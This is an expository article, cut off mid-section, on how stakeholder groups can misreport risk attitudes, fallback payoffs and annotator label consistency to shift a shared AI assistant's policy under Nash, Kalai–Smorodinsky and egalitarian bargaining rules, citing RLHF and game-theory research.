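# Strategic misreporting of preferences in bargaining over shared AI behavior

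## How reported preferences become one AI policy under three bargaining rules

Strategic misreporting means misstating one's preferences to get a better outcome from a collective decision. Economists have studied it for decades in voting, auctions and bargaining. It matters for AI because one language model may serve groups that disagree about how it should behave, and developers train such models on people's reported preferences. If a formula turns those reports into the model's behavior, a group that understands the formula may get behavior it likes better by misreporting its preferences.

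Suppose a health service runs a single assistant for medical questions. A patients' association wants plain, direct answers, while a doctors' association wants the assistant to hedge and refer people to a clinic. They are arguing about the assistant's policy, the rule it uses to choose its responses, possibly at random among several. Both associations have to live with the same policy, whereas if they were dividing money, each could spend its share as it liked.

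Training two separate assistants, roughly as research on personalized models does, would settle the dispute only if each group cared only about its own conversations. The doctors in this example care what the assistant tells patients, so a cautious assistant for their private use would give them almost nothing they want. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) also treats the preferences as belonging to separate parties and requires the result to be one collective policy.

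### Payoffs, fallbacks and three formulas

Bargaining theory starts by representing each group's preferences as numbers, called utilities. Because a policy may randomize, utilities must represent preferences over lotteries as well as sure outcomes, with the utility of a coin toss between two behaviors equal to the average of their utilities. If a group's preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, such utilities exist, and only their zero and unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

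Let t be the assistant's caution setting, from 0 (plain advice) to 1 (refer everyone to a doctor). If the doctors' utility is t, they are indifferent between a setting of 0.5 and a coin toss between 0 and 1. If their utility is √t, they prefer the certain 0.5, which has a utility of about 0.71, to the coin toss, which has an expected utility of 0.5. This preference is called risk aversion, and it corresponds to a concave utility function, which flattens as t rises.

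Every policy gives the groups a pair of utilities, and the feasible set contains all the pairs they could reach. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains that theorists take this set to be convex because the groups can agree to toss a coin between two agreements, which gives each group an expected utility equal to the average of the two. A group's disagreement payoff, d, is its utility if the groups reach no agreement, which in the example might mean having no assistant or keeping last year's unchanged. Its ideal payoff, a, is the most it could get from any agreement that leaves no group below its disagreement payoff.

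All three rules look only at agreements that leave every group i with a utility uᵢ of at least dᵢ. They differ in what they maximize:

- The Nash solution maximizes the product of the gains, (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ).
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution maximizes the smallest of the fractions (uᵢ − dᵢ) / (aᵢ − dᵢ). In a two-party problem it gives both groups the same fraction of their greatest possible gain.
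- The egalitarian solution maximizes the smallest of the raw gains, uᵢ − dᵢ.

A distinct set of properties singles out each rule. Nash proved in 1950 that his is the only rule whose outcome leaves no way to help one group without hurting another, treats symmetric groups alike, does not depend on the zero or unit of each utility function, and stays the same when other options are removed from the feasible set. Kalai and Smorodinsky rejected the last requirement and instead required that enlarging the feasible set never hurt a group as long as the other groups' ideal payoffs stay the same. Under Kalai's egalitarian rule, no enlargement hurts any group, but the outcome depends on the units of utility. Nash meant his rule to predict what rational negotiators would agree on, whereas an AI developer would use it as an arbitrator does, applying it to the preferences the groups report.

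Kıbrıs applies the rules to a negotiation over a tariff rate. The same algebra applies to the caution setting if both associations assign a value of zero to having no assistant. The table gives the setting t that each rule selects.

| Reported utilities | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients 1 − t, doctors t | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Patients 1 − t, doctors √t | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
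| Patients 2(1 − t), doctors t | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The last row differs from the first only in the patients' unit of measurement. Doubling their utilities doubles the Nash product at every policy, so the same policy still maximizes it. The factor of two cancels in the Kalai–Smorodinsky fraction, so that solution doesn't change either. The egalitarian rule compares raw gains, and the patients' gains now appear twice as large, so its solution moves toward the doctors even though nobody's preferences have changed.

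Anyone who wants to use the egalitarian rule therefore needs a common scale from somewhere outside the reports. One obvious way to get it is to stretch each group's utilities so that the disagreement payoff is 0 and the ideal payoff is 1, but the egalitarian solution on that scale is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. (This is why the two agree in the middle row, where both ideal payoffs are already 1.)

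### From comparison labels to utilities

Developers seldom ask anyone for a utility function. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and a statistical model turns the marks into scores. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance of preferring answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the gap between their utilities r:

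P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A utility gap of 0.5 gives the higher-utility answer a 62% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Training searches for the utilities that make the observed labels most probable. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying assumption that annotators perceive each answer's utility with random error that follows a particular distribution. Annotators therefore often disagree when two answers have similar utilities, and almost always agree when the gap is large.

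The fitting therefore treats consistent choices as strong preferences. An association's members might mildly prefer direct answers and choose them 62% of the time. If the association tells its annotators to always mark the direct answer unless it is plainly wrong, it can raise that figure to 88%. The fitted gap then rises from 0.5 to 2, four times its true value. Nobody has reported a false number, and an honest annotator might have given any one of the labels.

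Disagreement inside a group has a similar effect. If 62% of the patients' association strongly want directness and 38% strongly oppose it, a single score fitted to their pooled labels shows the same gap of 0.5 as it would if every member only weakly preferred directness.

Comparison labels do not reveal the disagreement payoff. Adding 10 to the utility of every answer leaves every gap the same, so the labels are exactly as probable as before. The level of utility, and with it the distance from "no agreement", has to come from a separate question to the group or from the designer. Zhong and colleagues have the designer set it by adding a fixed positive constant to every party's reward (the RLHF word for the fitted utility), large enough to keep all the values in the Nash product above zero. They note that the constant cancels out of every comparison, but that a different constant can lead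 to a different optimal policy.

A small calculation shows how much can hang on it. Let the assistant answer a share p of questions in the patients' preferred style and the rest in the doctors'. Let each association's true utility gap between the two styles be 0.5, and add a constant of 2.5 for both. The Nash product is

(0.5p + 2.5) × (0.5(1 − p) + 2.5)

which peaks at p = 0.5, an even split. Now the patients' annotators label with 88% consistency. Their fitted gap becomes 2, the first factor becomes (2p + 2.5), and the product keeps rising until p = 1. The patients get their way on every question. The Nash solution ignores a change of unit only if the disagreement payoff changes unit too. Here the labels stretched the patients' utilities while the constant stayed put, and the result is the same as if the patients had claimed a better fallback than they have.

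How the utilities are estimated also affects how much of the economic theory carries over. Bargaining theory needs utilities that describe choices between lotteries. Zhong and colleagues use fitted rewards as these utilities, valuing a policy by its average reward over prompts and responses, but the annotators never chose between lotteries. Suppose a group prefers medium caution to none 88% of the time, and high caution to medium 62% of the time. The fitted utilities are 0, 2 and 2.5. Medium caution is well above the midpoint of the two extremes, so the curve is concave and the group looks risk-averse. But the labels establish only that one comparison was easier than the other, and the group may be willing to gamble.

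How easy a comparison is doesn't show how important it is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives the example of correcting an obvious spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice. Annotators would prefer both corrections almost every time, so a Bradley–Terry model gives the two improvements about the same size. The problem is worse in real datasets, which typically contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, so the frequency of each preference has to be estimated from similar cases.

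To measure strength of preference directly, Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay for the better answer, across more than 25,000 pairs. Bradley–Terry implies that these values should follow a logistic distribution, but they were more peaked, with thinner tails. A model trained on the payment figures also predicted held-out payment figures with 56% less squared error than one trained on plain comparisons. Two limitations weaken this result somewhat: the better model was trained on the same quantity used in the test, and no money changed hands. The result still shows that the annotators' sense of importance contains information that win-or-lose labels leave out. However, willingness to pay doesn't measure attitude to risk, which would require offering the groups gambles between behaviors and recording which ones they take.

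### Two early proposals

Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's labels and fits one reward, and this already settles the conflict between groups, only without anyone deciding how. Halpern and colleagues set out the result: with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda score, the chance that a random annotator prefers the answer to a random alternative. Zhong and colleagues show what can go wrong with a case of three answers. Half the population gives A, B and C the utilities 1, ½ and 0, and the other half gives them 0, ½ and 1. In the pooled comparisons every pair is tied, so a single reward cannot pick out B as the compromise. Keep the two halves apart, apply the Nash or egalitarian formula, and B wins with ½ for each. (A coin toss between A and C would also give each half ½ on average. B wins outright because their analysis leaves out random policies.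 It would also win if the groups were averse to risk.)

The method records which party supplied each label, fits a reward for each party, and then searches for the policy with the highest collective welfare. Because the data are finite, it scores each policy on the least favorable rewards that the labels have not ruled out. The paper covers three measures of welfare: the Nash product, the average (utilitarian), and the value to the worst-off party (egalitarian). For the egalitarian measure, the March 2024 version used leximin, which breaks ties by looking at the next-worst-off party. The main theorem bounds the welfare lost through estimation error, and for a fixed set of parties the bound shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of labels. The theorem assumes that the labels come from each party's true reward, so if a party misreports, more labels from it only produce a more precise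 estimate of the wrong preferences.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) focuses on protecting minority preferences. Its method sorts annotators into groups without requiring group labels in advance. It assigns each annotator to whichever of several reward models best explains their labels, refits the models, and repeats. In each round of training that follows, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward under the current policy and adjusts the policy in that group's favor, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

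In one test with GPT-2, a small language model, 80% of the preference data favored film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% favored short ones. Training on a single reward produced cheerful, wordy text, while the max-min version produced cheerful, short text. A larger test used GPT-4 to simulate annotators with two opposed sets of tastes and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model to its starting point. On one dataset, it preferred the max-min model 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. The figures were 56% and 52% for a single reward trained on an even mix of annotators, and 55% and 45% for one trained on a ten-to-one mix. These comparisons rest on only 50 test prompts, so gaps of a point or two mean little, but the loss for the second group, the minority in the ten-to-one mix, is large. The experiments included no incentive to misreport,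 because the preferences came from a classifier, a length count and GPT-4 following instructions.

The max-min objective is the egalitarian solution with every disagreement payoff set to zero, and it has the same problem of scale. The algorithm finds the worst-off group by comparing the groups' fitted rewards, but the labels do not determine where zero lies on each group's reward scale. A group whose fitted rewards are shifted downward looks badly off under any policy.

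Most later work has tried to make these proposals less computationally demanding or more general. *MPO* (2025) criticizes MaxMin-RLHF for unstable training, because its objectives conflict, and for the computation needed to train several reward models and then run reinforcement learning. It proposes mixing diverse preferences after training instead. In the current version of their paper, Zhong and colleagues list extensions to users who vary continuously rather than falling into fixed parties, and faster methods for optimizing the welfare formulas. They also state that their guarantees assume "non-strategic feedback". Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues examined that assumption in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) and proved that both methods can reward a false report.

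### Misreports, noise and sabotage

A misreport is a report of preferences that differs from the true ones and is made to change the outcome. In bargaining it can concern a group's attitude to risk, its disagreement payoff, or which behaviors it values. A rule is strategyproof if no one can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. In symbols, write f for the rule, uᵢ for group i's true utility, and R for the reports of everyone else. The rule f is strategyproof if

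uᵢ(f(truth, R)) ≥ uᵢ(f(lie, R))

for every group, every possible lie and every R. This is a demanding standard, because honesty has to be the best report even against groups that are themselves lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues also define a looser version, in which a lie may gain a group something, but never more than a small amount ε. The most that a group could gain by lying in a given situation is its regret, the term in An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, who review attempts to train mechanisms that keep it low. They warn that computing regret means searching for the best lie, and that a weak search can make a manipulable rule look safe.

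An honest annotator who prefers direct answers 62% of the time will mark the other answer by mistake in 38 cases out of 100, and the Bradley–Terry model could not estimate the gap between the two answers without those mistakes. This makes it hard to say what counts as lying. If she goes back over a batch and corrects the labels that contradict her real preference, she makes the data more accurate but also changes it in her own favor. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this problem by defining misreporting in terms of the probabilities behind the labels. A labeler is truthful if the labels are random draws from the probabilities that the true reward implies, and misreports if they are draws from the probabilities of some other reward. The researchers then compare the labeler's average result in the two cases, so that lucky and unlucky batches cancel out.

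Strategic misreporting also differs from sabotage. Researchers who study corrupted training data typically look for training methods that limit the damage from an attacker who controls a small fraction of the labels and can alter them in any way. A strategic group may control every label it submits, which can be half of all the data when there are two groups, so defenses that assume corruption is rare do not fit. But the group wants a policy that is good by its own standards. It will lie only in ways that get it a policy it prefers, and it will tell the truth if that gets it the best result, so a designer can influence its reports by changing the rule. An attacker who wants the assistant to fail has no such reason to become honest.

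## Misreporting attitudes to risk

Whether a group should overstate or understate its risk aversion depends on the kind of agreement. For some kinds, risk aversion weakens a bargainer, as bargaining theorists often say, so the group should pretend to be bolder than it is. For others, it should pretend to be more timid. A group that misreports in the wrong direction will end up with a worse policy.

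The difference comes from which outcome lies in the middle of the group's ranking. If the group's best outcome has a utility of 1 and its worst has a utility of 0, making the utility function more concave raises the utility of every outcome in between. A higher utility for a compromise makes the group look easy to satisfy, so the bargaining rule gives it less, whereas a higher utility for having no agreement makes the group look hard to satisfy, so the rule gives it more.

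### When the agreement is certain

Take the caution setting t again. Let the doctors' utility be t^α and the patients' (1 − t)^β, with both exponents between 0 and 1, and let having no assistant be worth 0 to both. A smaller exponent means more risk aversion, and an exponent of 1 means indifference to risk. The Nash product is t^α × (1 − t)^β. Its logarithm, α ln t + β ln(1 − t), peaks at the same setting, where

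α/t = β/(1 − t), so t = α/(α + β)

If both exponents are ½, the setting is 0.5. If the doctors report an exponent of 1, it rises to 1/1.5, or 0.667. Both utilities run from 0 to 1, so Kalai–Smorodinsky and the egalitarian rule both make them equal. With the same reports, this means t = √(1 − t), which gives a setting of 0.618.

The lie raises the doctors' true utility from 0.71 to 0.82 under the Nash solution, or to 0.79 under Kalai–Smorodinsky. They lose nothing by misdescribing their attitude to risk, because the policy they get is a fixed setting with no gamble in it.

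A claim about gambles matters even when nobody ends up gambling. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains that the outcome in Nash's theory depends on the parties' preferences over lotteries whose prizes include the disagreement point. Suppose the offer on the table is 0.5 and the doctors could hold out for 0.6 at some risk that the talks collapse. They would accept a risk of at most 9% if their utility were √t, and at most 17% if it were t. At the Nash solution, both groups would accept the same risk of collapse to move the setting slightly further in their favor by the same amount. If the doctors claim to tolerate more risk, the setting has to move toward them before the two tolerances match again.

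Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved the general result in 1981. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) restates it for both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions: replacing one bargainer with a more risk-averse party who ranks sure outcomes the same way makes the opponent better off. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) notes that Nielsen extended the finding to any number of parties in 1984. The theorem compares parties whose attitudes to risk actually differ, but it is relevant to misreporting because a rule that works from reports treats a group willing to take risks and a group pretending to be willing in the same way.

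Under the Nash rule, a party that lies about its attitude to risk does best to claim to be as bold as the rules allow. Kannai (1977) showed this for bargaining over several goods, and *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) showed it for a single good. Both results assume that everyone knows how each party ranks the sure outcomes, so a party can lie only about the curvature of its utility, and that every reported function must be concave. Each party then has a dominant strategy (a report that is best whatever the others report), which is to report the least concave function that fits its known ranking. For a single good, or a single caution setting, that function is a straight line.

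Rausser and Simon show that the outcome under the Nash rule depends on the percentage by which a party's reported utility rises when its share rises by 1%. For t^α the figure is about α percent. It cannot exceed 1% for any concave function that starts at 0, because at any point such a function is no steeper than the straight line from the origin to that point. A linear report reaches 1% everywhere, so it moves the setting as far toward the doctors as any concave report could. In this example, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule chooses the setting at which the two groups' reported utilities are equal. Every concave curve from 0 to 1 lies on or above the straight line, so a linear report gives the doctors the lowest reported utility at each setting, and the setting must move furthest toward them before the utilities are equal.

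Each group can therefore work out its best report without knowing anything about the other, and for a risk-averse group that report is false. If every group makes its best report, a single good is divided equally, an equilibrium discussed in a later section. Groups differ in how far they can misreport. In an example from Gómez's *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (2003), the more risk-averse party gets a third of the goods when both parties report honestly, and its best permitted lie raises this to half. The other party cannot counter this because its true utility function is already the least concave one allowed.

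Gómez's main objection is to the restriction itself. A group willing to misstate its utility function has no reason to stop at functions that show risk aversion, and it might claim to enjoy risk. If the patients honestly report √(1 − t), the doctors can report 1 − √(1 − t), which curves upward. The two reported utilities now add up to 1 at every setting, the Nash solution gives each group ½, and the setting that does so is 0.75. That beats the 0.667 from a linear report. It is also the highest fixed setting the doctors can get, because the Nash solution always gives each party at least half of its greatest reported gain. (A coin toss between the extremes scores equally well under these reports, so the doctors would bend the curve slightly less to break the tie.)

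But this kind of lie can backfire. If the doctors report t⁴ and the rule may randomize, the Nash solution gives them the kind of gamble they claimed to like, with roughly a 58% chance of a setting near 0.98 and a 42% chance of 0. Their true utility from that gamble is 0.58, less than the 0.71 they would have got by reporting honestly. The best report also depends on what the patients report, so there is no longer a dominant strategy. Gómez accepts that an arbitrator may refuse reports that are not concave, and an AI developer could do the same.

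Rausser and Simon also challenge the standard result, which applies to a party that is more risk-averse about every gamble. They prove that for any bargainer there is another who is more risk-averse about all gambles except those that might end in breakdown or something comparably bad, and who does better against every opponent under both rules. The caution setting can illustrate their general result. Suppose the doctors report (t^0.4 − 0.23)/0.77 for settings above 0.1 and, below that, a straight line joining the curve to zero. On gambles between settings above 0.1, this report shows more risk aversion than their true √t. A plain report of t^0.4 would lower the Nash setting from 0.5 to 0.44, but this one raises it to about 0.53.

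Subtracting 0.23 helps the doctors because it brings every tolerable setting closer in value to having no assistant, which makes them appear more willing to let the talks fail. Under the Nash rule, what they get depends systematically on their attitude to gambles that might end in no agreement, but not on their attitude to gambles between good outcomes. A lie about risk therefore works by changing how bad it appears to be to reach no agreement.

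### When the agreement is itself a gamble

Now suppose the assistant has only two ways to answer a question about a worrying symptom. It can suggest a likely diagnosis (behavior A, which the patients want) or decline and refer the person to a clinic (behavior B, which the doctors want). The policy chooses A with probability p. Each group values its favorite at 1, the other group's favorite at 0, and no agreement at 0.25. The expected utilities are p and 1 − p, so the Nash product is

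(p − 0.25) × (0.75 − p)

which peaks at p = 0.5.

The patients feign risk aversion by reporting the square root of each of their utilities. This leaves their utilities of 1 and 0 unchanged, so the policy's expected utility is still p, but it raises their reported utility for no agreement from 0.25 to 0.5. The product becomes (p − 0.5) × (0.75 − p), which peaks at p = 0.625. Kalai–Smorodinsky and the egalitarian rule also select 0.625. If the patients had instead followed the advice for riskless agreements and feigned a taste for risk by squaring their utilities, their reported utility for no agreement would have fallen to 0.0625 and p to 0.41.

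Roth and Rothblum identified this reversal in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (1982). It arises when a possible agreement is a lottery that may leave a party worse off than if the talks had failed. The more the party dislikes risk, the better the odds it needs before it will agree. In the example, any policy with p below 1 may leave the patients with a referral, which they like less than no agreement. Nash's solution therefore gives them better odds, and it gives the same odds to a group that only pretends to dislike the risk. For games in which the disagreement outcome is certain, Roth and Rothblum work out when risk aversion helps, hurts or makes no difference.

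With these three outcomes, the lie has the same effect as inflating the disagreement payoff because both produce the same report. Once A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, the patients have only the utility of no agreement left to state. It equals the chance of A at which they would be indifferent between accepting the policy and walking away. The true chance is 25%, but they report 50%. The designer receives 0.5 whether a group insists on 50% because it hates gambling or because it has a good alternative. As with inflating the payoff, exaggerating too much rules out agreement. A fifth root instead of a square root would put no agreement at 0.76, and since the doctors need an expected utility of at least 0.25, no policy would satisfy both reports.

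The patients can misreport their attitude to risk only because one outcome falls between their best and their worst. If failing to agree were exactly as bad for them as B, they would have only the values 0 and 1 to report, and taking the square root would change neither. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) describes a family of laboratory games that use this fact. Players divide lottery tickets, each of which adds to its holder's chance of winning a fixed prize, and a player who doesn't win or doesn't agree gets nothing. Because each player has only two possible payoffs, a player's utility is the probability of winning, whatever the player's attitude to risk.

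Adding a good compromise also makes the lie less effective, at least in one example. Suppose the assistant could describe the possible causes and urge a clinic visit, and both groups value this behavior, C, at 0.6. With honest reports, all three rules select C. If the patients instead report the square roots of their values, their reported value for no agreement rises to 0.5, which helps them, but their reported value for C rises to 0.77, which makes them look content with the compromise. The Nash solution stays at C. Kalai–Smorodinsky moves to a policy with a 2% chance of A and C otherwise, and the egalitarian rule moves to one with a 9% chance of A.

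These results all assume that groups maximize expected utility. *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (Volij and Winter, 2002) instead uses Yaari's dual theory, in which attitudes to risk affect how people weigh probabilities, not how they value prizes. Under this theory, risk aversion affects the bargain only if the outcome is random, and then greater risk aversion increases a party's share. If groups think this way, these results no longer support the claim that risk aversion weakens a party's position, but a party can still gain by appearing cautious about a gamble.

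### Which case fits an AI policy

Whether a randomizing policy exposes a group to risk, as in the second case, depends on what the group cares about. Reinforcement learning describes a policy as a probability distribution over actions, which *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) matches with a mixed strategy in game theory. This match is between mathematical objects, so it doesn't establish that every randomizing policy is a lottery for the group.

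Suppose the assistant suggests a diagnosis half the time, choosing afresh for each question. The person asking faces a gamble, but the patients' association may care about the overall mix. Over 10,000 questions, the share of diagnoses will fall between 49% and 51% about 95 times in 100, so the association faces a nearly certain outcome. If its utility is a concave function of the share, and failing to agree is as bad for it as a share of zero, the first case applies and it gains by pretending to be indifferent to risk. If the developer instead tossed a coin once, before release, to decide how the assistant would behave all year, p would be the same but the association would face a real gamble.

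The formula a developer uses to value policies may rule out one of these readings. Zhong and colleagues value a policy by its average reward, so giving a group's preferred answer twice as often adds twice as much value. Under that formula, a group cannot claim that its utility is nonlinear in how often each answer is given. It can misreport only the values it assigns to particular answers and to having no agreement.

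Even when an agreement involves a real gamble, feigning risk aversion can help only if one of the possible outcomes is worse than the fallback. If failure to agree means no assistant at all, the patients may well prefer an assistant that refers everyone. If it leaves last year's fairly helpful model running, they may prefer that model. This difference greatly changes the effect of the lie. The table gives the Nash probability of A when the two lower outcomes swap places in both groups' rankings and the patients misreport by taking square roots or squares of their utilities, with no compromise behavior available.

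| True value of the other group's favorite | True value of no agreement | Honest | Patients feign more risk aversion | Patients feign a taste for risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.63 |

The behaviors, the rule and the lies are the same in both rows. If a group misjudged whether it would rather have the other side's assistant or none, it could take the square root expecting to gain, but instead lose two thirds of what it would have received by reporting honestly.

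A tolerable fallback reduces the gain from misreporting but doesn't reverse the advice for agreements with certain outcomes. In the caution-setting example, the true utility is √t for the doctors and √(1 − t) for the patients. Assume now that failing to agree is as good for each group as a setting a tenth of the way from its worst to its best. If the doctors report a linear utility for everything, including the fallback, the Nash setting rises from 0.5 to 0.56, compared with 0.667 when the fallback was as bad as each group's worst setting.

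Most disputes about an assistant's manner seem closer to the first case. Caution, directness and length all come in degrees, so a group can usually get a middle setting. If groups report concave utilities, a middle setting is at least as good for everyone as a gamble between the extremes, so the rules don't need to include randomization. A group that lies is then likely to pretend it is more willing to take risks than it is. The second case fits choices that have no good middle, such as whether to answer a kind of request or refuse it, where each group would rather keep the existing model than lose.

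With comparison labels, a group can tell either lie without anyone mentioning risk. The group in the earlier example looked risk-averse because its fitted utilities for no, medium and high caution were 0, 2 and 2.5. For it to look indifferent to risk over the same range, the two gaps would have to be equal, at 1.25 each. Its annotators could produce that result by choosing the more cautious answer about 78% of the time in both comparisons, instead of 88% in the easy one and 62% in the hard one. A later section examines methods that a designer can use to avoid this problem because they don't require measuring the curvature of utility.

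### What happens in laboratory bargaining

Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker ran three experiments with paid participants to test both predictions, that risk aversion is a disadvantage in general and that it is an advantage when agreements are lotteries that may turn out worse than disagreement. The study first circulated in 1985 as *Risk Aversion in Bargaining* and appeared in a journal in 1988. The results modestly supported the theory. At the stakes used, risk aversion may have mattered less than focal points, which are divisions that stand out to both players as the obvious place to settle.

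The ticket games that Roth and Schoumaker review illustrate how strong focal points can be. In one version, one player could win $20 and the other $5. Two divisions of the tickets stand out: equal chances, or a 20% chance for the $20 player and an 80% chance for the $5 player, which equalizes average winnings. Nash's solution depends only on the players' utilities, which don't change when one player learns the size of the other's prize. Yet in the first experiment of this kind, players who knew only their own prize agreed on very close to equal chances, while those who knew both prizes moved markedly toward equal average winnings. Roth and Schoumaker's own experiment then manipulated what players expected of their opponents, and players with different expectations received different payoffs.

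Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl (2014), in *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant*, studied bargaining in which the agreement itself carried risk. One player negotiated a fixed payment, and the other took the rest of a sum whose size depended on chance. The players who bore the risk obtained a premium for it, in some cases large enough to leave them better off than if the sum had been certain. This fits Roth and Rothblum's idea that a party must be compensated for accepting a gamble. However, the finding is about exposure to risk, and does not show that more risk-averse players obtained a larger premium.

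Parties who bargain face to face may also gain from a different misreport than parties whose agreement is set by a formula. Osborne, in *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, studied two parties who each make a demand and then wait for the other to give in. More risk-averse parties concede earlier. When the parties can also choose their opening demands, the less risk-averse ones can gain by appearing more risk-averse, even though the agreements contain no lottery. For agreements like these, the same pretense would leave them worse off under Nash's solution.

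These results give an AI developer little reassurance. The experiments measured how people with different attitudes to risk fare against other people, who notice round numbers, have ideas about fairness and can refuse to concede. A bargaining formula applied to submitted utilities has no focal points. Doctors who overstate their tolerance for risk to such a formula will get the full 0.667, even if risk aversion had little effect among people bargaining for a few dollars.

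## Inflating the payoff from having no agreement

A group can also lie about how well it would do without the others. Comparison labels don't reveal this disagreement payoff, so a designer may have to ask for it. Any group that answers has a reason to exaggerate. Pretending to be risk-averse has the same effect when the agreement is a gamble, but exaggerating the disagreement payoff works for any kind of agreement.

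### What "no agreement" could mean

In the tariff negotiation that Kıbrıs describes, everyone knows that if the talks fail, the old tariff stays and the candidate country does not join the European Union. With a shared AI system, the result of failed talks is less obvious. The health service might keep last year's assistant, each association might build its own, or patients might have no assistant at all.

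Suppose a new assistant with caution setting t is worth t to the doctors and 1 − t to the patients. Last year's assistant has a setting of 0.2 and is less accurate, so each group values it half as much as a new one with the same setting. The doctors have more money, so an assistant of their own would be worth 0.4 to them, while the patients would value their own at 0.2. With these payoffs, all three rules give the same setting.

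| If the groups don't agree | Doctors' fallback | Patients' fallback | Setting under all three rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's assistant stays | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Each group builds its own | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| There is no assistant | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Even without any lying, the setting ranges from 0.35 to 0.60 depending on what happens if the groups fail to agree. The groups therefore have a reason to argue about that outcome before they report their preferences.

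Keeping last year's assistant if there is no agreement helps the group it already suits. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) describes the usual form of RLHF as relying on a reference model, so developers will often have such a model available. Everyone can try the old assistant, so a group can lie about how much it likes the assistant but not about how the assistant behaves.

That still leaves room to gain, as a model of veto bargaining in *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) illustrates. One side proposes a policy and wants it as high as possible. The other wants the policy as close as possible to its own ideal point and can veto the proposal, which leaves the policy at 0. If that ideal is 0.3 and the proposer knows it, the proposer will offer 0.6, which is as far from 0.3 as the status quo is. But if the vetoing side could convince the proposer that its ideal is 0.15, the proposer would offer 0.3, the vetoing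 side's true ideal.

If the comparisons include last year's answers, the developer can estimate their value from the same labels it uses for the other answers. A group that overrates last year's answers then also raises the scores of similar answers from the new model. The doctors think the old assistant is too bold, so overrating its answers would push the policy toward more boldness than they want.

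The option for each group to build its own assistant leaves the most room for lying, because its value depends on things outsiders know little about: the group's budget, staff and data, and whether it would really build one. The value also depends on what the other group builds. The doctors care what patients hear, so a blunt assistant built by the patients' association might leave the doctors worse off than if nobody had an assistant.

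Nobody can check how much a group would mind having no assistant. The doctors could say that they would rather have no assistant than one set below 0.4. Some methods avoid asking by fixing each group's payoff from having no agreement in advance, which a later section examines. For example, *Fairness-Aware Meta-Learning via Nash Bargaining* (2024) treats groups in the training data as bargainers and sets their disagreement point at zero.

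Kıbrıs points out that, in bargaining theory, an agreement needs everyone's consent, but any party can cause disagreement alone. If a developer intends to release an assistant whatever happens, no group has that power. The disagreement payoff is then only a number in a formula, so a group can exaggerate it without risking a real breakdown.

### Why a better fallback brings a better agreement

Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, studied what happens when one party's disagreement payoff rises and nothing else changes. Under the three best-known bargaining rules, that party's payoff from the agreement rises too. Bossert (1994), in *Disagreement point monotonicity, transfer responsiveness, and the egalitarian bargaining solution*, confirmed this for all three, in the sense that the party's payoff never falls.

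The reason differs slightly from rule to rule. If the doctors raise their claim and the agreement stays where it is, their reported gain shrinks. The egalitarian rule makes the smallest gain as large as possible, so it moves the agreement toward them. The Nash rule maximizes the product of the two gains, so percentage changes matter. Adding 0.01 to the doctors' payoff raises their factor in the product by 2% if their reported gain is 0.5, but by 5% if it is 0.2, so a smaller reported gain makes it worth taking more from the patients. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, the doctors appear to get a smaller fraction of their possible gain. Their claim also rules out the agreements the patients would like best, which lowers the patients' ideal payoff and makes the patients appear to get a larger fraction of theirs.

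With three or more groups, one group's lie may also benefit another group. Suppose an insurer joins the talks and values caution exactly as the doctors do. If every group honestly reports a fallback of 0, the Nash setting is 0.67. If the doctors instead claim 0.3, the setting rises to 0.73, and the insurer, which reported honestly, gains as much as the doctors. Thomson found that bargaining rules in general do not prevent such side effects, and Bossert names the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules as two that don't.

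Bossert also proves that under the egalitarian solution, a rise in one party's disagreement payoff lowers every other party's payoff by the same amount. His proof assumes that the rule can equalize gains exactly, by discarding utility if necessary. For a single caution setting, this would require a way to make the insurer worse off without helping anyone. If the rule instead maximizes the smallest gain, the setting moves from 0.5 to 0.65 and the insurer benefits here too.

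### The same lie under the three rules

Thomson's result gives the direction of the change but not its size. The comparison that follows is an original calculation from the definitions of the three rules, not a published result. Let the feasible agreements have the frontier

u₁² + u₂² = 1

This is the frontier for the risk-averse groups in the earlier example. The doctors' utility is u₁ = √t and the patients' is u₂ = √(1 − t), so the squares add up to 1. Both true disagreement payoffs are 0. If both groups are honest, then by symmetry all three rules give a setting of t = 0.5 and a utility of 0.707 for each group.

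Now the doctors claim a disagreement payoff of 0.3 and report everything else truthfully.

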